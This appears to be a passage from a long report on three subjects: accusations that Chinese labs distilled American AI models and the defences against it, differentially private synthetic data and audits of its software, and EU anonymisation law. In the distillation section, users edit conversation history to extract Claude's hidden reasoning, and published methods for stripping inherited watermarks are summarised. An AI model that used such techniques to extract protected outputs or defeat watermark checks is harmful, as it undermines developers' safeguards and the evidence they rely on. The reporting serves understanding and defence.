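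In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies allege that these six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

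The list of models that the agencies say DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 is hard to interpret. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after the original R1 and V3 and so could have contributed only to later updates. The agencies also date this copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either American model was publicly available. These inconsistencies make the details of the accusation less reliable, but they don't refute it.

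Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

Learning from another model's outputs is also ordinary practice. OLMo 2's published post-training data, for example, includes text written by OpenAI models. Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and the three agencies agree that it is legitimate and useful. In an article on the February accusations, Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice" begins. Critics point out that AI companies trained their own models on books and web pages without asking the owners.

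Anthropic objects to competitors doing this secretly, through fake accounts and in breach of its terms, so its complaint is mainly about how they got access. It also warns that copied models will probably lose the original's protections against misuse, such as help with biological weapons. This is plausible because examples chosen to teach coding contain few refusals, but in February Anthropic gave no test results to support it.

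### Restricting access

Limiting each account may not stop bulk copying, because the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, a number a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt that all target the same narrow ability. It has also tightened identity checks for the types of account that distillers used most, and it shares technical information with other AI companies and cloud providers.

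Hiding the model's reasoning protects its most useful training material. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but found that some users were editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal it. It changed its service to prevent this. Developers who edit conversations for legitimate reasons must now adapt their software, or may have to pay for more output.

Anthropic reported the first results in October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that its new methods have reduced the amount of data harvested by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. However, Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and the figure for reasoning tokens does not cover what a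 student can learn from Claude's final answers and code.

Blocking distillers also affects ordinary customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the detection system has a false positive rate below 0.1%, but that customers may have to pay for requests it wrongly blocks. If one request in 1,000 came from a distiller and the system caught 90% of those, then at a false positive rate of 0.1% it would correctly block 900 requests out of a million and wrongly block 999. More than half of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

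Controls on a company's own service are also limited because distillers don't have to use that service. Martindale writes that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that preventing competitors from buying other people's conversations with a model is harder.

### Making outputs worse training material

The three agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that, as the teacher model generates text, slightly favours words that would make a stand-in student model perform worse if it trained on that text. On mathematical problems, actual student models learned much less from the altered reasoning than from ordinary reasoning by a teacher of similar accuracy. Stronger alterations also reduced the teacher's own accuracy more.

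That experiment did not include a distiller who was actively trying to get around the defence, for example by checking answers, discarding the bad ones or comparing several teachers. The agencies themselves say that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Secretly altered answers could also harm a customer whom the company mistakes for a distiller. That customer might not notice anything wrong, as they would if their request failed.

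### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark can help a company prove copying, though it does not prevent it. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" and which is "red". The generator slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice this bias, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green words.

Students can pick up hidden traits from a teacher's text, and a watermark can be one of them. If a student has never trained on watermarked text, about half of the words it writes should be green. If it writes T words and g of them are green, the strength of the evidence is

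z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

Suppose 51% of the student's words are green. In a sample of 10,000 words, z is 2, which would happen by chance in about one in 44 tests. In 100,000 words, z is 6.3, which would happen by chance in less than one in a billion. The calculation treats each word as independent, so the tester must remove repeated phrases before counting.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether watermarked training text can be detected in student models. With access to a student's weights, the researchers could detect it even when it made up only 5% of the training text. The probability of a result that strong by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

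A determined distiller can remove an inherited watermark, however. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found two ways to do so completely. One paraphrases the teacher's text before training, and the other corrects the student's word choices as it writes. The second kept most of what the student had learned and required little extra computation. Watermarks are therefore more likely to catch careless or accidental copying than copying by a company that expects someone to test its model.

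## Generators trained with differential privacy: methods, costs and audits

A hospital that wants a proven limit on what its synthetic records reveal about real patients has to add randomness somewhere between the real records and the released file. Developers add it to the generator's training, to counts taken from a table, to votes on candidate records, or to a language model's choice of each word. All four approaches can satisfy the same definition of differential privacy, but they suit different kinds of data. Software meant to implement them has often leaked more than its stated epsilon allows.

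### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. For each example, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers describing how the error changes with each weight. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a random batch of examples and moves the weights in the opposite direction. DP-SGD, the standard private version, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, then adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the batch's gradients.

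Suppose a tiny generator has two weights, the limit is 1, and the batch contains four patients.

| Patient | Gradient | Length | Gradient after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| C | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |
| D | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (−0.3, 0.4) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 1.5). The computer then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each part. If it draws 0.7 and −1.1, the noisy sum is (1.6, 0.4) and the average is (0.4, 0.1). With a step size of 0.1, training lowers the two weights by 0.04 and 0.01.

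Clipping keeps patient A from dominating the update and ensures that adding or removing any one patient moves the sum by at most 1, a change the noise helps to hide. In this batch the noise also hides most of what the generator should learn, since the average without noise would have been (0.225, 0.375). Private training therefore needs very large batches. In a batch of 4,000 patients with the same mix of gradients, the sum would be (900, 1,500) and the same noise would hardly matter.

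Every training step uses some of the privacy budget, and accounting software tracks the total. Each step uses less if its batch is drawn at random, because any given patient is absent from most batches.

Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, showed that fine-tuning an existing language model this way produces useful synthetic text. Developers usually put a label, such as a product type and review score, before each private text, and later use the same labels as prompts. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend the method for text and images when the data holder has more than about 10,000 examples. It works better than the alternatives on data unlike anything in the model's original training. But it requires the model's weights and a lot of computing power, partly because training clips each example's gradient separately. Smaller models need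 less computing power and can sometimes match larger ones. In a 2025 experiment that Ponomareva and colleagues describe, a model with 140 million parameters, guided by noisy counts of the topics in the private data, did as well as one with 1.5 billion, or slightly better.

### Fitting tables to noisy counts

Tables allow a simpler approach, which has three stages:

1. Select some small tables of counts, such as the number of patients with each combination of smoking status and lung disease.
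2. Measure those counts in the source data and add noise to them.
3. Fit a distribution over whole records that comes as close as possible to all the noisy counts, and sample synthetic records from it.

The fitting stage is necessary because noisy counts are inconsistent with one another. Suppose 40 smokers and 30 non-smokers have lung disease, and the noisy counts are 43 and 28, for a total of 71. Another noisy table, of lung disease by age, might give a total of 66. Fitting produces a single distribution that is a compromise between them. This stage doesn't access the real records, so it uses none of the privacy budget.

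The best-known methods differ mainly in how they select. MST measures every column on its own, then uses some of the budget to find strongly related pairs of columns that link the whole table together, and measures those. AIM works in rounds and concentrates on the counts that the data's users say they need. In each round it compares its current synthetic distribution with the real data and gives each candidate table of counts the score

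w × (error − √(2/π) × σ × n).

Here w is the table's importance to the users, the error is the total difference between real and synthetic counts, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and n is the number of cells. The subtracted term is the error expected from the noise alone. If σ is 20 and w is 1, a table with 10 cells and an error of 500 scores about 340. A table with 1,000 cells and an error of 900 scores about −15,000, because the noise would be expected to cause far more error than that. AIM picks tables at random but strongly favours high scores. If its accuracy stops improving, it uses more of the budget on each round, which makes larger tables worth measuring.

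*The Importance of Being Discrete* (Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) reports that benchmark studies have consistently favoured these methods over neural networks, especially for simple tasks on tables with fewer than 32 columns. Generators built on language models have begun to compete, and can use general knowledge, such as the fact that teenagers rarely have doctorates. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, AIM still beats them on most realistic datasets. It loses when the important patterns involve many columns, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of columns. To use AIM, a hospital would also have to condense each patient's history into one row, and would lose any pattern that the selected counts did not capture.

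None of these methods guarantees accuracy on every dataset. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) cites early theoretical results that make it unlikely that any efficient private algorithm could preserve even simple statistics in all cases.

### Steering a public model with votes

Companies that sell access to their best models don't release the weights, so customers can't train those models with differential privacy. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced Private Evolution, which leaves the model unchanged. The idea is that a large public model can already produce something close to most private records but rarely does so by chance, so the method uses the private data only to choose among the model's outputs.

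Suppose a clinic wants synthetic versions of 800 patient complaints.

1. A public language model writes 500 complaints from a prompt that contains no private information.
2. The clinic converts the real and synthetic complaints to embeddings. Each real complaint counts as one vote for the synthetic complaint nearest to it.
3. The clinic adds noise to the totals and keeps the synthetic complaints with the most votes.
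4. The model rewrites each of these in several ways, and the clinic repeats the vote with the new candidates.

Removing one real complaint changes one candidate's vote total by one in each round. If three candidates receive 60, 12 and 1 votes and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the first will almost certainly survive, but nobody could tell the third from a candidate with no votes. The method therefore tends to lose rare complaints.

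Ponomareva and colleagues recommend Private Evolution for fewer than about 5,000 records or an epsilon below 1, because private training produces poor results in those cases. Private Evolution also doesn't require sending the private text to the company that runs the language model. But someone has to write good prompts without looking at the private data, and the public model must already be able to write about the subject. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025) reports that the method performs much worse than private training when the private data is unlike the model's training data, and suggests using a simulator in place of the model.

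Tables have been a weak point. *Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) adapted the voting rounds to tables, and Ponomareva and colleagues cite it as evidence that language models need fine-tuning to produce good tables. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026) presents a newer version for tables, so their conclusion may be out of date.

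### Adding noise as the text is written

*Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) puts private texts into a language model's prompts and protects each token as the model chooses it. In a simplified version, the data holder puts each of 100 private texts into its own prompt and asks for a similar text. For each prompt, the model gives every possible next token a score. Software limits the scores to between −10 and 10, averages each token's scores over the 100 prompts, and divides the averages by a temperature of 2. It then picks a token with probability proportional to e raised to its divided average, adds the token to all 100 prompts, and repeats the process.

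If removing a text sets its scores to zero, each average changes by at most 0.1, or 0.05 after the division. A token's weight and the total weight of all tokens can each change by a factor of at most e^0.05, so the token's probability changes by a factor of at most e^0.1. Each token therefore has an epsilon of 0.1. For a text of 200 tokens, adding these gives a total epsilon of 20, while the advanced composition theorem gives about 8.9 with a delta of 0.00001.

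This privacy loss per token limits how much text the method can produce. Earlier studies produced fewer than ten texts at reasonable privacy levels, whereas Amin and colleagues produced thousands. They used a more precise privacy analysis and avoided the loss for tokens that a model could predict without the private data, which helps most with structured text such as forms. Using a separate group of private texts for each synthetic text also keeps the loss from adding up across texts. Even so, Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that 1,000 private texts yield only about 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens at an epsilon of 10. They recommend the method for short texts and quick prototypes.

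| Method | Best suited to | Access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Private gradient training | More than about 10,000 texts or images | Weights |
| Noisy counts | Tables with a moderate number of columns | None |
| Private Evolution | Small collections on subjects a public model knows | Outputs only |
| Private prediction | A few short texts | Scores for each next token |

### What a stated epsilon covers

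A privacy guarantee for each record can be weak for a person with many records. To protect patients instead of visits, a hospital can keep at most five visits per patient and train the generator with a fifth of the intended epsilon. This discards data and adds noise, though better privacy accounting for DP-SGD reduces the noise needed. Emails are harder to protect this way, because the hospital would have to limit how many messages in the training data involve each person as sender or recipient.

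Developers working with text have more freedom to choose a privacy unit that makes their guarantee look stronger. Splitting every document into paragraphs creates more examples, which makes a low epsilon easier to achieve, but the guarantee then protects only one paragraph at a time. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore consider comparisons between systems with different text units largely meaningless.

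The meaning of epsilon also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. For the same epsilon, a guarantee that covers replacing one record with another is about twice as strong as one that covers adding or removing a record. Some private prediction methods report an epsilon that depends on the private data. One study reported an epsilon of 0.147 on that basis, which is not comparable with an epsilon that holds for every possible dataset.

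Ponomareva and colleagues write that companies and researchers now widely use epsilon values up to 10. Above 10, they do not consider the formal guarantee meaningful on its own and call for additional protection, including audits. They also think an epsilon of 1 or less is not yet practical for training large language or image models.

The guarantee normally covers only the private data used to adapt a public model. If a patient's story was on a website that the model trained on earlier, private fine-tuning doesn't stop the model from repeating it. Google avoided this problem with VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters released in September 2025, by training it privately from the beginning, with an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google described the model's abilities as similar to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier, which shows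 how much such a broad guarantee can reduce accuracy.

Any later step that uses the private data also needs a share of the privacy budget. A data holder with a total epsilon of 10 might use 9 to fine-tune a generator and 1 to choose the synthetic texts that best match the real ones. If it made that choice without noise, the claimed total of 10 would be false.

### What the noise costs

The loss of accuracy depends partly on how the data is prepared. Methods based on noisy counts need categories, so they divide numbers such as age or income into bins. Ganev and colleagues tested binning with six generators on three datasets, at an epsilon of 1. Accuracy improved as they added bins, then fell, because finer bins contain fewer people and the noise is larger relative to their counts. Choosing the best binning method and number of bins improved the generators' scores by 9% to 44% over the usual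 20 bins of equal width. A poor result at an epsilon of 1 may therefore be partly due to poor binning.

Bins of equal width can also distort the data badly. In an American census dataset, capital gains range from 0 to 100,000 dollars, but 91% of people have none. With 100 equal bins, all of these people fall in the bin from 0 to 1,000 dollars. If the generator then picks a random value within the bin, the typical person ends up with a gain of about 500 dollars.

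With enough data and a larger epsilon, synthetic data can lose little of its usefulness, as with Meeus and colleagues' synthetic film reviews at an epsilon of 8. The loss is greater for rare groups. Suppose a hospital divides an epsilon of 1 evenly among 20 tables of counts and uses Laplace noise, a common choice. Each count is then off by 20 on average. That is an error of 1% for a group of 2,000 patients but 200% for a group of 10, which may vanish from the synthetic data or appear several times too large. Clipping has a similar effect in neural networks, because unusual patients tend to have the longest gradients.

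*Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2022), by Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, found that some private generators over-represented minority groups and others under-represented them. In both cases, classifiers trained on the synthetic data lost more accuracy on the minorities. This is hard to avoid because differential privacy limits memorisation, which, in Feldman's theory, can be necessary for accuracy on rare cases. A company that needs to recognise a rare disease may have to obtain more real cases or use public medical knowledge.

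### Bugs that break the guarantee

A privacy proof applies to an algorithm, but the software that implements it may behave differently. In *What do you want from theory alone?*, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024) audited six implementations of three algorithms: MST; PrivBayes, which fits a Bayesian network to noisy counts; and DPWGAN, a neural network. All three algorithms had placed in the top five of a 2018 NIST competition in which experts checked the entries.

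Each experiment used 10,000 generators trained on two datasets that differed in one record. Most of the generators were used to develop an attack, and the last 2,000 were used to test it. The measured epsilon in the tables below is the smallest epsilon consistent with the attack's success.

| Flaw | Where they found it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The program reads ranges and categories from the private data | Four of the six programs | Nearly perfect attacks on a vulnerable record |
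| The program reuses the same random seed | The DPWGAN version in Synthcity, a software library | The noise is the same every time, so it hides nothing |
| The program adds too little noise | An older PrivBayes version in DataSynthesizer, another library | Measured epsilons of 2.03 and 3.92 where the program stated 1 and 2 |
| The length of training depends on the exact number of records | The DPWGAN competition entry | A measured epsilon of 35.8 where the program stated 0.1 |

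The competition's reviewers had missed the last flaw. It appeared only when the stated epsilon was below 0.7 and the batch size was 1, an odd setting that an ordinary test would probably skip. DataSynthesizer's PrivBayes also leaked slightly more than its stated epsilon. The auditors could not identify the cause, but it was probably another preparatory step that used the private data.

Distance tests would have missed many of the violations. The attack based on counts found violations in 16 of 24 experiments, but one based on the distance to the closest synthetic record found them in only seven. In the nine experiments it missed, the distance attack was close to guessing, while the attack based on counts had an AUC of at least 0.95.

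The auditors reported the flaws in February 2024. By May, two of the software teams had responded, and one of them had added a warning for users. The latest version of Synthcity still contained both of its flaws.

### Value ranges read from the private data

Stadler and colleagues found that a program can expose a record with extreme values if it reads each column's range from the source data. Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of this flaw in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*. They used measurements of 4,898 wines and targeted one with extreme values in two columns. Its values were 289 and 440, while the next highest in those columns were 146.5 and 366.5.

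The researchers ran Stadler and colleagues' attack on PrivBayes and MST, each with an epsilon of 1. When the programs read the ranges directly, the attack was almost perfect. When the researchers supplied the ranges separately or estimated them privately, the attack was no better than guessing in all but one combination.

The private estimate sorts the values into very wide bins whose edges are powers of two, adds noise to the count in each bin, and takes the outermost bins whose noisy counts are clearly above zero. One wine with an extreme value can't reliably push a bin over that threshold. In their separate study of binning, Ganev and colleagues estimated that this step reduces the synthetic data's usefulness by about 4% on average. That seems a small loss for closing such a large leak, and a hospital can avoid it by taking its ranges from a public codebook.

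When the ranges were estimated privately, the attack failed even with the generator's own epsilon at 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection. It also failed at every epsilon against an unusual wine whose values lay within the range of the other wines. Some published attacks on supposedly private generators may therefore have detected little besides the leaked range. An auditor who relied on this attack alone could approve a generator with almost no noise.

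### How close attacks come to the limit

Annamalai and colleagues also measured the leakage after removing the problem with ranges. They used tiny datasets, some with only three columns, designed to make one record as visible as possible. The table gives the epsilon they measured when the stated epsilon was 4. Where the paper gives slightly different figures for the same test, the table shows both.

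| Program | Attacker sees only the synthetic data | Attacker sees the trained generator | Attacker also interferes with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (Hazy, a supplier) | 2.64 | 3.23–3.35 | Not tested |
| PrivBayes (DataSynthesizer) | 4.35 | 4.62 | Not tested |
| MST (competition entry) | About 0 | 2.06 | Not tested |
| MST (SmartNoise, a library) | About 0 | 3.10–3.22 | Not tested |
| DPWGAN (competition entry) | About 0 | Far below 4 | 2.88–3.02 |

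Under the worst conditions, an attacker with the generator can therefore learn almost as much as the proven limit allows. The figures also give a hospital reason to keep the generator private if it can, although the zeros for MST and DPWGAN may only mean that the attacks on the synthetic data were poor.

These are extreme cases, and a typical patient in a large dataset faces much less risk. Such cases are used to find errors that can seem harmless in ordinary tests but be serious for one person.

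There is also a limit to the epsilon an audit can prove. With about 1,000 test generators on each side, an audit using the general method can prove an epsilon of at most a little under 6, even if its attack never makes a mistake. The auditors therefore could not detect the noise error in DataSynthesizer when the stated epsilon was 10. For algorithms that use Gaussian noise, a more specialised method can prove much larger values.

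The computing time is manageable for small tables. Training 10,000 generators took between 35 minutes and about 14 hours on one server, depending on the program. Training a large language model that many times would be impractical, so auditors of text generators plant many canaries in a single training run.

### Does clustering expose people in private data?

Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi reported in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (December 2025) that synthetic data leaks membership in the training set "even when the generator is trained with differential privacy". Their experiment does not show that any generator violated its privacy guarantee.

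The attacker requests many synthetic records, groups similar ones into clusters, and takes the most central record of each cluster. The researchers tested this attack on four public datasets with six generators. Two of the generators, PrivBayes and PATE-GAN, were differentially private. PATE-GAN trains several models on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their combined votes. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the central record lay within a certain distance of any real record.

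This measures similarity, and the attacker never decides whether a particular person was in the data. Every generator trained on the full dataset, so there were no non-members from which to calculate a false positive rate. The paper also states no epsilon for either private generator, so there is no limit to check the results against.

Even a generator that had learned only about the population would be expected to produce records close to real ones. Suppose it trains on half of a census and produces a cluster around married men of 40 who work 40 hours a week. The record at the center of the cluster will be close to real men in the training half and equally close to men in the other half. The method is especially likely to find such matches because it looks only at crowded regions. It discards rare synthetic records as noise, although outliers are often the people most at risk.

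The private generators' records were usually further from the real data than those of the non-private generators. PrivBayes was an exception on the census data, where its average distance was 0.027, compared with 0.066 for CTGAN and 0.291 for TabDDPM, neither of which was private. The paper's summary also contradicts its measurements. According to the summary, the success rate of the private generators was below 10% at a distance of 0.1 on the census and bank data, but at least 90% of the central records from PrivBayes on the census data were within 0.052 of a real record.

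The experiment shows that an outsider can use synthetic data to learn what common kinds of people in the source data look like. Differential privacy allows this, and organizations usually publish synthetic data for this purpose.

Mustaquim and colleagues recommend removing or altering central synthetic records that lie very close to real ones. With a private generator, this would break the differential privacy guarantee, because the filter would use the source data without adding noise.

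### Public releases and company products

Israel's Ministry of Health published synthetic records of the country's 2014 births in February 2024. Shlomi Hod and Ran Canetti, who helped design the release, describe it in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024). The ministry used PrivBayes with a total epsilon of 9.98. Besides the final training run, that total covered preparing the data, trying different settings and checking the results against the ministry's accuracy standards, which all used the real birth records. Many projects leave such steps out of their totals.

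An epsilon of 9.98 is still large. Under the basic formula, an attack's true positive rate can be up to about 21,600 times its false positive rate, so the formula gives no useful limit unless the false positive rate is below about 0.005%. The US Census Bureau's epsilon for its state-level 2020 data is similar, at 10.6. Both agencies published a figure that outsiders can examine, but neither figure provides a strong guarantee against every possible attack.

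*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* names Microsoft and Apple as users of Private Evolution. In April 2025 Apple described a related system for studying how people use email. Apple generates synthetic messages and sends their embeddings to the devices of users who have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares these with a few recent emails and reports the closest match through a differentially private procedure. Apple learns which synthetic messages are selected most often overall, and the emails stay on the device. Judging how well this protects a user requires the epsilon for each report and the number of reports a device sends over time, because the privacy losses add up.

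Microsoft has also worked with the International Organization for Migration, a United Nations agency, on a private synthetic dataset about human trafficking. The dataset describes relationships between victims and perpetrators, so a programming error like those Annamalai and colleagues found could put people in danger. Holders of such data have good reason to audit the exact software version they use, with the same settings, before each release.

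## Legal tests and technical standards for making and using synthetic data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. If a European hospital gives a company a synthetic file that is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't limit how long the company keeps the file, what it uses it for or whom it gives it to. If the file is personal data, the company needs a legal basis for using it and, because the records concern health, a special exemption as well.

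The legal test is whether someone could identify a patient from the synthetic file by means "reasonably likely to be used". A file can fail this test even if no row belongs to a real patient. The result depends on the cost and time needed to identify someone and on the available technology, so it can change as attacks improve.

### Whose ability to identify people counts

A hospital that gives a file to an outside company can recognise patients in it that the company cannot, because the hospital holds the real records. Until recently, it was unclear whether the hospital's ability to recognise them was enough to make the file personal data in the company's hands. The leading case on this question concerned a failed Spanish bank.

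The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the auditing company Deloitte, with a code in place of each commenter's name. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would see their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

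In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU set aside a lower court's ruling against the EDPS and sent the case back. Under the full judgment, republished by Lexploria, coded data is not always personal data for everyone. The comments in this case could be anonymous for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other data. A method of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, money and work.

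The judges added two limits. If Deloitte passed the comments to someone who might be able to identify the authors, the comments would be personal data for that transfer and for whatever the new recipient did with them. The SRB had to tell the authors about Deloitte in any case, because that duty arose when the SRB collected the comments and could identify the authors.

The case was about real comments, but the same definition of personal data applies to synthetic records. A synthetic file could therefore be anonymous for the company even if the hospital could recognise a patient in it. It could become personal data again if the company gave it to an insurer with matching records. If patients are still identifiable to the hospital, the company's inability to identify them doesn't excuse the hospital from telling them about the company.

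### The draft European guidelines on anonymisation

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, explains how to apply the legal test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines are not law, but they come from the authorities that would investigate a hospital. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July and took comments until 30 October, but had not published a final version by early December. The final version will replace an opinion from 2014, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

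Under the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that allows different treatment, so an attacker can identify someone without knowing their name. The likelihood of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero. The draft sets out three criteria.

| Criterion | What the data must not allow |
|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Finding a unique combination of values that relates to one person |
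| No Linkage | Connecting a record to other data about the same person |
| No Inference | Drawing a conclusion about an identifiable person that depends on the data and could affect that person's rights or interests |

Data that meets all three is anonymous. Data that fails one needs further analysis because, for example, a unique record may still be impossible to trace to anyone.

The draft discusses synthetic data and AI models under the No Inference criterion. It treats both as representations of correlations in the original data, which someone who knows some facts about a person could query to learn others. That description fits a generator that has learned only general patterns. If a generator has copied a patient's record, the hospital also has to consider the other two criteria.

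The same criterion covers membership inference. In the Board's example, someone analyses a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club and works out that Alex's data was used to make it, which reveals that Alex is a member of the club.

### Separating personal information from general knowledge

The Board does not count conclusions drawn from general patterns, such as the link between smoking and lung disease, as a violation. In one of its examples, a bank learns from anonymised loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and uses that pattern to assess a new applicant. The conclusion affects the applicant but does not come from the applicant's own data.

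To tell the two cases apart, the Board prefers tracing how someone reached the conclusion. If that's impossible, the data holder can run the anonymisation process twice, once on the original dataset and once on a copy without the person's data. The conclusion reflects the population if it follows equally well from both results, but depends on that person's data if it follows only from the first.

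Differential privacy rests on this comparison, although the Board doesn't use the term when it describes the test. Suppose an insurer has a method for deciding from a synthetic file whether John Smith has diabetes. With files made without his record, the method returns yes 30% of the time. If the files are differentially private and delta is negligible, adding his record can raise that to at most 33% when epsilon is 0.1, and to 74% when epsilon is 1. When epsilon is 10, the limit is above 99.99%. A data holder can therefore use a small epsilon as direct evidence that a file meets the criterion. But the draft doesn't specify how large a difference is acceptable, so it's unclear which values of epsilon are small enough.

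### Protecting every person in the data

A dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. The Board also writes that an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person. An average score therefore can't establish that a file is anonymous. In Stadler and colleagues' experiment, CTGAN files exposed one hospital patient almost perfectly, even though attacks on typical patients failed. Those files would be hard to defend as anonymous under this rule.

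However, an inference violates the criterion only if the attacker has good reason to believe the result. The Board gives the example of someone who infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation but gets only one right and cannot tell which. This does not violate the criterion. The example is consistent with the argument for measuring attacks at low false positive rates.

The rule is less clear for weaker attacks. An insurer whose suspicion about someone rises from 1% to 29%, as in the earlier example, would usually be wrong but might still charge that person more. The draft requires enough confidence "in the circumstances at hand" to treat people differently, which could cover this case, but it gives no success rate that would meet this standard.

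### Which attackers to consider

The draft's list of possible attackers includes rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. Not all are relevant to every release, but the Board warns against dismissing an attacker for lack of motive, since motives are hard to prove and can change. Lacking the skills for an attack also doesn't rule the company out if it could easily hire someone who has them.

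A data holder can normally assume that people will obey the law, unless there is evidence of a real risk that they won't. A promise in a contract is less reliable. The hospital could make the company promise not to identify patients, but it would have to consider whether it could check and enforce that promise. It would also have to combine the promise with technical protection.

The Board thinks time and cost rarely rule out existing attacks, and expects AI agents to make them even cheaper. The experiments on synthetic tables support the first point, since most attacks took days or less. Getting the right background information is often harder, as with Annamalai and colleagues' attack on a hidden field.

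The data holder can carry out the assessment in two ways. The contextual approach is to consider what each possible recipient could do. The simplified approach is to ignore differences between recipients and check whether identification is possible at all. This may lead the holder to treat anonymous data as personal, but it avoids overlooking someone's resources. The holder can also combine the two approaches by first looking for any attack that could work and then checking whether anyone is likely to be able to use it.

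Making the synthetic file uses personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis, must tell patients about it and should keep records of how it made and tested the file. Calling a file anonymous also carries a legal risk. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the company IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymised data that was not anonymous.

### When a generator counts as anonymous

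The hospital may also want to share its generator. According to Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024), a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, even though it contains only numerical parameters, because those parameters can still hold information about people that someone could extract. A model designed to supply personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous.

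Other models need a case-by-case assessment. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must be very unlikely for every person in the training data:

- Someone with direct access extracts that person's data from the model.
- Someone obtains that person's data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

The first condition matters even if the hospital plans to offer only query access. A filter that stops a generator from printing real histories may reduce the risk from queries, but it does not protect against someone who obtains the weights. But authorities may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one anybody can download.

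The opinion lists several kinds of evidence that authorities can consider, none of which is decisive by itself. They include how the developer chose and reduced the training data, whether training limited overfitting, and whether it used an effective technique such as differential privacy. Authorities should also look at tests against current attacks, including attribute inference, membership inference, exfiltration, repetition of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. Model inversion means working backwards from a model to features of its training data.

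The Board recognises that passing such tests "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". This matches the technical point that a failed attack does not put an upper bound on leakage.

Ideally, the developer's records should describe the attackers it considered and who tested the model, when, how and with what results. They may also include the ratio of training data to parameters, which is worth recording because in the MIDST follow-up experiments, larger models leaked more and models with more training data leaked less. An authority can find that the developer has failed to meet its duty of accountability if the records don't let it confirm that the protection works.

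The opinion covers only models trained on personal data, so the company's diagnostic model falls outside it if the synthetic file is anonymous and the company trained the model on nothing else. If the file is personal data, the company has to assess the model too.

### Matching the legal risks to attacks

Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that an assessment should start with the generator rather than a single synthetic file. How much the generator has memorised is usually unknown, and testing one file covers only a small part of what clients with query access can obtain.

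They match each of three risks used in the 2014 opinion and in British guidance with a type of attack. A successful attack is evidence that the data holder has not dealt with the corresponding risk.

| Legal risk | Type of attack | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out: isolating one person | Differencing, which compares the generator's behaviour with and without a target's record | None given |
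| Linkability: connecting datasets to identify someone | Membership inference | Stadler and colleagues' shadow models, DOMIAS, the MIDST attacks |
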